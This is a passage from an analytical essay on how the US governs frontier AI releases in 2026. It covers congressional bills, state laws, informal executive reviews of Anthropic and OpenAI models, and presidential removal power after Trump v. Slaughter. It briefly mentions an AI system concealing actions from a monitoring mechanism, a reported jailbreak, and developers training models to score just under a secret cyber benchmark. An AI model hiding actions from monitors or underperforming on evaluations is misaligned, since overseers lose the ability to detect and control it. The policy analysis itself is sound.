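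The outgoing Congress has passed no licensing law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Franzen (2026) writes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. They also plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Different parties will control Congress and the presidency, which is the condition under which Levinson and Pildes expect rivalry between the branches to work.

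The rivalry will produce hearings more easily than laws. On the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so even on those early figures Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation, because that is what the administration wants.

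The president could also keep his informal control over releases by vetoing a law that restricts it, so he has little reason to sign one that does nothing else. But he wants a limit on state AI laws, which Congress could offer in exchange. The main House proposal began with a similar bargain. According to the research institute LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support displacing state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act.

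### What the main bills would grant

Obernolte and Trahan published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, permanent by statute, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI's standards would be voluntary, but large developers would have to write and follow plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and report serious safety incidents. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

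Seven weeks later the two representatives and four colleagues turned the draft's frontier provisions into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote a narrower bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Both bills let an official stop a model in an emergency, but neither requires a licence before release.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
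| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| Standard for an order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has already happened |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What the order can do | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Cut off users or shut the system down |
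| Maximum civil penalty for defying it | $10 million a day per violation | $20 million a day |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, once the order is final | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
| Expiry of an order | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, renewable | None stated |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government licenses auditors instead of models. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed auditor, which reports at least every six months. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only the Secretary can then issue an order, so a public official makes the final decision, as the telecommunications ruling suggests one should.

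The bill gives the Secretary broader power than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. Under a literal reading, the *risk* must exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might read the power more narrowly because the bill calls it an emergency power, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be imminent.

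The procedure also gives the Secretary several jobs. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment and, if the danger seems too urgent, without warning the developer. The developer may ask for a hearing, but the Secretary or someone the Secretary chooses conducts it. Courts can hear only constitutional claims until the order becomes final, so a developer may have to stop work for up to 45 days on one official's judgement. That is defensible for a real emergency, and the Secretary must send Congress the order and its basis within three days. A final order can be renewed every 90 days without limit, but each renewal needs a new finding that a court can review.

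In *Youngstown* terms, the bill's most important clause makes this procedure the only way anyone in the federal government, "including the President", may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any informal order given for that reason would move from the zone of twilight to the lowest ebb, and the developer could sue to stop it. But the clause has a large gap, because an official who gave a different reason, such as trade policy or a risk that was not imminent, could argue that it did not apply.

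Both bills let officials change which companies they cover. Anderljung and colleagues feared that a regulator would keep widening its own reach, and the FRONTIER Act prevents this by letting the Commerce Department raise the computing and spending thresholds but never lower them. However, if better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, the department could not extend the law to cover them, even though it must take algorithmic progress into account. The AI Kill Switch Act requires annual updates to its definitions and lets officials broaden or narrow them. Its list of factors to consider probably satisfies the intelligible principle test, but it restrains officials less than the FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering thresholds.

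The AI Kill Switch Act limits the executive mainly by allowing it to act only after an incident. That could be too late in some cases, since unintended conduct counts as an incident only once it has killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. But a system that conceals an action from a monitoring mechanism also triggers the Act, even if it does no harm, unless this happens during structured testing. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, which leaves the courts to decide whether a minor concealment could justify a shutdown.

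Neither bill gives the Senate a vote on the official who would do the technical work at the Commerce Department. The Secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary for AI Security and would only have to consult that person before issuing an order. Requiring Senate confirmation would be an easy way to add a check before any emergency arises.

The proposal closest to pre-release control is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

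### The states as rival lawmakers

The states, which Madison saw as a second safeguard against abuses of power, legislated on frontier AI before Congress did. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, another frontier safety bill, in 2026. The California and New York laws rely on disclosure and penalties, and neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

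Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot by itself preempt, or displace, a state law. Preemption must come from the Constitution, a federal statute or a rule that a statute authorises. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. A failed proposal is weaker evidence of Congress's wishes than a prohibition, but *Youngstown* shows that judges may consider it.

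Supporters of federal control appeal partly to the founders. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, recalls their fear that conflicting state rules would damage the national economy and leave Congress too weak in a crisis. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that developers cannot train a separate model for each state as easily as out-of-state pork producers can raise some pigs separately for California. That option was part of the reason the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined animals in 2023.

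This argument is strong for release decisions. Suppose ten states could each block a model nationwide, and each wrongly refused a safe one 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, a safe model would be approved by all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A single national decision avoids this compounding of errors. The argument is much weaker for disclosure, because a developer can write one safety framework and publish it everywhere with some extra paperwork.

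The best argument for state laws is that independent bodies may notice what a single regulator misses. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* proposes a federal minimum that states may exceed. States would add less technical knowledge if they all relied on the same developer reports. But their officials answer to different voters and often belong to a different party from the president, so they may act when federal officials have political reasons not to.

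In its history of earlier technologies, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area and usually divides or shares it with the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would divide authority by type of risk, leaving states free to regulate risks other than cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Dividing authority by function fits the arguments better. The federal government would decide on the release and withdrawal of models, and states could require disclosure and sue over harm.

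The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, bars states from imposing new obligations on developers about disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, the subjects where separate rules do the least damage. The June draft would have limited preemption to three years, but the bill sets no end date. It is also unclear whether "new" obligations include those in laws already in force. If they do, the bill could suspend state requirements immediately, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire auditors would not start for at least a year.

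In return, state attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal disclosure rules. This would preserve part of the states' role as a check, since a state could act if the Justice Department did nothing. But if the Justice Department later sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop, even if federal officials then settled for very little.

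## The executive: how US release reviews came to work like licences in 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded an order by President Biden that had required AI companies to submit safety tests to the government. Eighteen months later, Trump's officials were clearing OpenAI's best model for release. Congress had passed no law giving them that power. They established it in about nine weeks through an executive order, a letter to one company, a request to another and a secret framework.

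The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By early May, White House officials were briefing executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to vet new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have early access to new models but no power to block them. A month later, Trump adopted much the same design, at least on paper.

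### An offer of voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, but it cannot by itself oblige a private company to do anything. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), therefore offers developers a procedure that they are free to ignore:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities.
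2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as covered frontier models.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

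The order's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although press reports often describe them as ending when the public gets it. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage may last, so even a developer that cooperates fully has no date by which it can expect to release the model to everyone.

The section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite the section as a source of licensing power, but they could still look for that power in another law, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer pressed to submit a model could not sue under the order on the ground that submission was supposed to be voluntary.

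The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not in itself qualify a model. The choice of the NSA also creates a conflict of interest. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that uses such models will probably understand them better, but it also has a reason unrelated to safety to want early access.

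The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so officials could start work without asking Congress for new money.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to stop two models that were already in use. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse, to the public. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. This type of letter notifies a single company that it now needs an export licence.

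The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied anywhere in the world, even to foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

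The letter cited a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The department had also advised for years that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers soon challenged the order's lawfulness in court. But developers had now seen that one official could take a released model off the market in an evening.

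In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and it disputed how serious this was. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

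On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic had added safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The controls lasted 18 days, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order to last much longer, up to 45 days. But the bill would have required Lutnick to send Congress the order and its basis within three days. The bill might not have applied, because its exclusive procedure covers restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, and the letter was based on export control grounds.

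### OpenAI waits for clearance

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a series of three models, the strongest called Sol. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a preview for about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

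OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. The first customers were those the government had cleared.

OpenAI presented this as voluntary cooperation, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the company released the models the next day.

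No public order required OpenAI to wait. The sequence of events suggests that the company had Anthropic's experience in mind, but does not prove it, because OpenAI also regarded Sol as its most capable model yet for cybersecurity and had its own reasons for a phased release. OpenAI's explanation that the preview was "the strongest path to broader availability" is better evidence, because it implies that the company did not feel free to launch whenever it liked.

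At a House hearing in mid-July, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how widely a model spreads, and that companies now know it could use them on anyone who ignores the route in the June order, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler thus saw export controls as a reason for companies to volunteer, though his answer does not establish what OpenAI's managers thought in June.

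### Choosing the first customers

In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set up. The White House (2026) describes it as a system for collecting reports of software flaws, deciding which are most urgent and getting them fixed. The announcement does not cover who may use a frontier model.

CNBC gave a different account on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter who said the government was now dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both companies had previously chosen the partners for their cybersecurity programmes themselves, but now needed government approval for those lists. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. According to Quartz (2026), one of CNBC's sources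 said that Gold Eagle would make the decisions.

That last detail is doubtful. It comes from an anonymous source, the official announcement does not support it, and *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, treats the clearinghouse and the review of models as separate tracks. The main claim is much better supported because it does not depend on Gold Eagle. The executive order provides for officials to help select partners, Lutnick's second letter exempted only some organisations, and OpenAI has described submitting names.

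Early proposals for AI regulation dealt mainly with whether a developer could release a model, and much less with who should get it first. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model weeks before its competitors can find and fix its own weaknesses sooner, and a software company can build products on it. Without published criteria, an organisation that officials leave out cannot show that it qualified.

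### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for voluntary review. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff went over it with developers. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported, but the public did not learn which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

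Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said that only participating companies would see the document. The order does not require officials to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

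Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a published test of hacking ability could guide attackers, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that reason does not extend to the procedure. Officials could publish the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners and the title of the person who makes the decision without revealing any test questions.

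Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan a model and its launch around them, while one that has not must guess. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

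The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) set out what outsiders did not know. If Madison was right that written limits on power ("parchment barriers") are weak, secret limits are weaker still, because outsiders cannot tell when officials have broken them.

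### Autumn promises and the Federal Trade Commission

In late September the administration added a publicly reported agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. As "morally binding" implies, the plan has no legal force.

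Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of control over models, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

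On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates for the September promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
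| Minimum in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors' work itself has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act would make regular audits compulsory for the largest developers.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry has a much firmer legal basis. Congress long ago gave the Commission power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

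This kind of inquiry examines what a company has already done or told its customers, so it does not delay the next release. It may still influence what developers build. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The inquiry could also give the voluntary promises some force. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the Commission could argue that the company has deceived its customers. Andrew Ferguson, the Commission's chairman, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he helps to obtain the promises and leads the agency that could act if companies break them. This may make enforcement quicker, but it gives companies a reason to treat the task force's requests as more than voluntary.

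### Who did each job

The executive order spreads the work over several agencies, but the two cases of June and July followed a different pattern.

| Job | Executive Order 14409 | Anthropic, 12–30 June | OpenAI, 26 June–9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | NSA director, using a classified benchmark | Secretary of Commerce, with no published standard | Administration officials, with no published standard |
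| Testing | Federal agencies, if the developer offers access | CAISI, by Kessler's account | OpenAI and outside testers, with a preview for the government |
| Deciding on release | The developer | Secretary of Commerce | OpenAI, once officials had cleared it |
| Choosing early users | Developer and government together | Secretary of Commerce, for Mythos 5 | OpenAI proposed names and officials approved them |
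| Hearing objections | No procedure | Commerce Department, in negotiation | Administration officials, informally |

In the Anthropic case, the Commerce Department did every job. Lutnick, who heads it, signed the first letter, granted the exemptions and lifted the controls, and CAISI is part of the department. He stopped a model even though the executive order gives the department only an advisory role, requiring that it be consulted about the benchmark and the framework.

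When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that an is-informed letter does not require those departments' formal approval, and that the June letter had not gone through interagency review. So the decision to make Anthropic apply for licences received less scrutiny than a licence application would have.

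Requiring other departments to agree would have slowed the response to a real danger. As a compromise, one department could act alone for a few days, but the others would have to confirm the order for it to last longer. The controls stayed in force for 18 days, which was long enough for other departments to review them.

Kessler also denied that the letter was "based on a phone call". Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington, had asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. The department has not published that assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether any warning from Amazon was self-interested, correct or both.

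The hearing is a fair example of what congressional oversight can do. It revealed the lack of interagency review, but only about two weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls. Most of the criticism came from Democrats, but Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. He had some leverage because the bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

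### Licensing without a statute, or a last resort

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Officials now determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank is liberal and distrusts Trump, but critics on his own side have reached a similar view. Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, describes an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

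Conner worries mainly about favouritism. He imagines the administration secretly granting early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and denying it to the Democratic National Committee, or blocking one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family has invested in the competitor. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He does point to a real dispute between the administration and Anthropic, which the Defense Department has been trying to designate a supply chain risk. He concedes that the June controls may still have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

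The administration's defence is that it faced an urgent risk and used the law it had. Fable 5 was already on the market, officials believed that someone had found a way past its safeguards, and the voluntary framework was still weeks away. A licensing statute might have taken years. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence might use them. The controls were also brief, ending once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards.

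This is a reasonable defence of the letter, but it does not cover what came afterwards. An emergency in June does not explain why the procedure was still secret in October. Officials use a last resort when cooperation has failed, but Kessler described the same power as a standing reason to cooperate. Sunstein's rule that executive authority must be "granted, not asserted" also becomes more important over time, because officials can ask Congress for a power they expect to keep using.

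For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two models. OpenAI never formally needed one for GPT-5.6, and could have released the models to everyone on 26 June without breaking any published rule, but it waited for clearance. So in practice the reviews worked like licences for these two developers. The evidence does not show that every developer of a frontier model needed permission.

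Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Under *Chadha*, an override would require a new law, which the president could veto, so disclosure and judicial review would be the main checks on the power.

People who favour strict control should also worry that the informal system works badly on developers that publish their weights. Pressure works well on a company that runs its models on its own computers, because it can switch them off when officials send a letter, but published weights cannot be recalled. Officials would have to reach the developer before publication, through a review that it is free to decline.

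## Checks inside the executive: dismissal, civil servants and AI systems in their place

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce who stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026 and later released them, keeps his post only as long as the president wants him there. If he had refused to send the letter, the president could have replaced him the same day. Many designs for regulating frontier AI try to avoid this weakness by giving the decision to an independent agency whose heads are protected from dismissal. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, for instance, proposes a seven-member commission with fourteen-year terms to certify frontier models.

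A licensing decision helps or harms one company, so it should depend on test results, not on how well the company's managers get on with the president. Commissioners who will keep their jobs whatever they decide have less reason to do the president favours. Madison accepted permanent tenure for judges for much the same reason. But the Supreme Court ruled out this design in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic.

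### How removal protection worked

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 with five members, no more than three of them from one party. They served staggered seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Under those rules a seat came free about every 17 months, so a new president who inherited a hostile commission and waited for vacancies would have needed roughly three to four years to appoint a majority. The old chair usually resigned after a change of president, which shortened the wait. The protection therefore delayed presidential control without preventing it, and it kept members of the other party on the commission, where they could see the evidence and object.

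In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, before his term ended and without giving any of the causes listed in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the Commission did not exercise the president's executive power, because it filled in the details of laws for Congress and helped to judge cases. The justices added that an official who serves at someone's pleasure cannot be relied on to resist that person.

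Humphrey was a poor example of neutral expertise. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his *Slaughter* opinion that he was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that the Commission had investigated. Protecting officials from removal by the president does not stop an industry from capturing them.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by the 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled what was left of that decision.

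Chief Justice Roberts argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. The officials who help him use his power, so he must be able to dismiss those he no longer trusts. Roberts relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the First Congress, where Madison defended the president's power to dismiss officials as part of a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officials to the president and then to the community.

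Roberts counted the Commission's rulemaking, in-house judging and lawsuits as executive power, and wrote that this was "not a close case". An AI licensing body would also write binding standards and apply them to particular companies, so its heads would almost certainly fall under the same rule.

Roberts defended the result on practical as well as historical grounds. Following Hamilton, he argued that when several people share executive power, the public cannot tell who is responsible for a bad decision. With one president in charge, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also thought that agencies independent of the president tend to depend on politicians in Congress instead.

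Humphrey's career supports that last remark. The argument about blame is harder to apply to decisions about AI models. A presidential election is a single vote on hundreds of subjects, and a second-term president will not face another. Voters also cannot blame anyone for a decision they never hear about, and officials kept the 2026 framework for reviewing models secret.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution mentions no way to remove officials except impeachment, and that Congress and presidents had been creating protected commissions since 1887. She agreed that accountability matters but said that continuity and impartiality do too, and she would have let the elected branches balance the three. She also warned that rules on party balance and fixed terms lose their force once a president can dismiss every member of the other party. The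 Commission had only two members left when the Court ruled, which supports her warning.

Both sides cited Madison. In 1789 he said there might be strong reasons for the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose work partly resembled judging, not to serve at the executive's pleasure. Sotomayor took this as support for removal protection. Roberts answered that Madison proposed a fixed term, "unless sooner removed by the President", with the Senate's consent needed for each reappointment. Roberts's argument is stronger, because the proposal is more specific than the remark. But the proposal also shows Madison looking for another check on an official whose work was partly like a judge's, and Congress could still require fixed terms and Senate consent to reappointment.

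Gorsuch voted with the majority but was plainly uneasy about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed presidents would not control them, but presidents now do. A company that survives one agency's investigation may still be ruined by a hostile rule from another. Frontier developers already deal with two agencies that answer to the same president, the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission. No public evidence shows that the two have acted together against a developer, but the law no longer protects the Commission's members from dismissal if they refuse to do so.

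### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined the three *Slaughter* dissenters in a five-to-four majority.

The Federal Reserve's governors serve fourteen-year terms unless the president removes them "for cause". Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Supreme Court let her stay in office while she challenges the dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the justices held that the president had to give her notice and a chance to answer the charges, perhaps only in writing. Courts can also review whether the cause is serious enough and how closely it relates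 to her duties. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cook meet that standard.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its historical predecessors. The First Congress created a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders, not the president, and the Second Bank of the United States was similarly independent. The majority concluded that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from political interference, and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. Justice Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and thought the history needed more than a few paragraphs. The exception also depends on a single vote, as Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out.

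An AI licensing body would very probably fail if it claimed the same exception, though it has a respectable case on policy grounds. Its decisions would be technical, a president would be tempted to interfere with them, and even a suspicion of interference could ruin public trust in its approvals. But the Court decided *Cook* on historical grounds, and the Congressional Research Service expects courts to look for founding-era precedents when other officials seek protection. A licensing body has no obvious precedent of that kind. Slaughter's side offered three early boards, which dealt with war debts, the mint and the national debt, but Roberts found that the president could remove their members too. The old national banks also did much of their work through their own business, whereas a licensing body would tell other companies what they may not do.

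Congress might then try giving the Federal Reserve the power to license AI, so that the licensing officials share its protection from dismissal. This would be reckless, because the central bank could lose its independence in a dispute over an AI model. Sotomayor asked what happens if Congress gives the bank functions beyond its historical ones, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) lists how much executive power the bank may exercise among the open questions.

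### What Congress can still do

*Slaughter* left questions about several kinds of official to later cases. The table applies the decision's reasoning to the jobs in a licensing system. Answers other than a plain "no" or "yes" are predictions.

| Job | Can Congress protect the official from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Writing binding standards | No |
| Granting or refusing a licence | Almost certainly not |
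| Suing developers for penalties | No |
| Hearing appeals in a specialised tribunal | Unsettled |
| Testing models and reporting to Congress, with no power over anyone | Probably |
| Deciding cases as a federal judge with life tenure | Yes, and the Constitution already does |

Where Congress cannot protect officials from dismissal, it can make dismissing them less useful. Requiring Senate confirmation helps, since a president who dismisses an official must then find a successor the Senate will accept. A president could get around this by giving the real work to someone the Senate has not confirmed. According to testimony from the Congressional Research Service, Congress faced this problem with diplomatic envoys, and in 2021 it required confirmation for any such post with significant legal authority, whatever its title. An AI statute could do the same for anyone who makes decisions about a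 model. It could also require technical qualifications, exclude people who recently worked for a developer, and limit how long a temporary official may make the decisions. Madison's plan for the Comptroller would add a short term, with a new Senate vote when it ends.

Requiring written findings protects the evidence, though not the official. Suppose a statute forbids any licensing decision without written reasons that respond to the testers' report, and requires both documents to be sent to Congress. The president can still dismiss an official who finds a model dangerous, but the report stays on file, and a successor who wants to license the model has to explain what was wrong with it. This is probably the best substitute for removal protection, because it costs little and does not depend on anyone keeping a job.

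The legal position of a separate tribunal for appeals is less certain. Roberts left open the status of judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and a tribunal that only heard appeals would resemble those courts more than the Federal Trade Commission. Sotomayor objected that the majority had not explained why such judges should be exempt, given that it treats judging inside the executive as executive power. Sending appeals to the ordinary federal courts would be safer.

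Stable funding helps a testing laboratory plan and hire, but self-funding would not make Aipolis's commissioners any harder to dismiss. It would also take away Congress's power over the commission's appropriations, one of the few checks Congress has left.

Finally, Congress could put part of the work outside the executive. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and he cited an earlier ruling that separates investigating and informing from enforcing. A congressional laboratory could therefore test frontier models and publish the results. It could not block a release, and it would need a law requiring developers to give it access. But it would produce evidence that the executive did not control, and such independent evidence is the reason divided authority is worth having in Laffont and Martimort's model of regulators and bribes.

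Before *Slaughter*, Congress could hope to give the power in a licensing law to a commission. Now such a law gives that power to the current president and every later one, which strengthens the case for narrow powers and expiry dates.

### Officials who can refuse, delay or disclose

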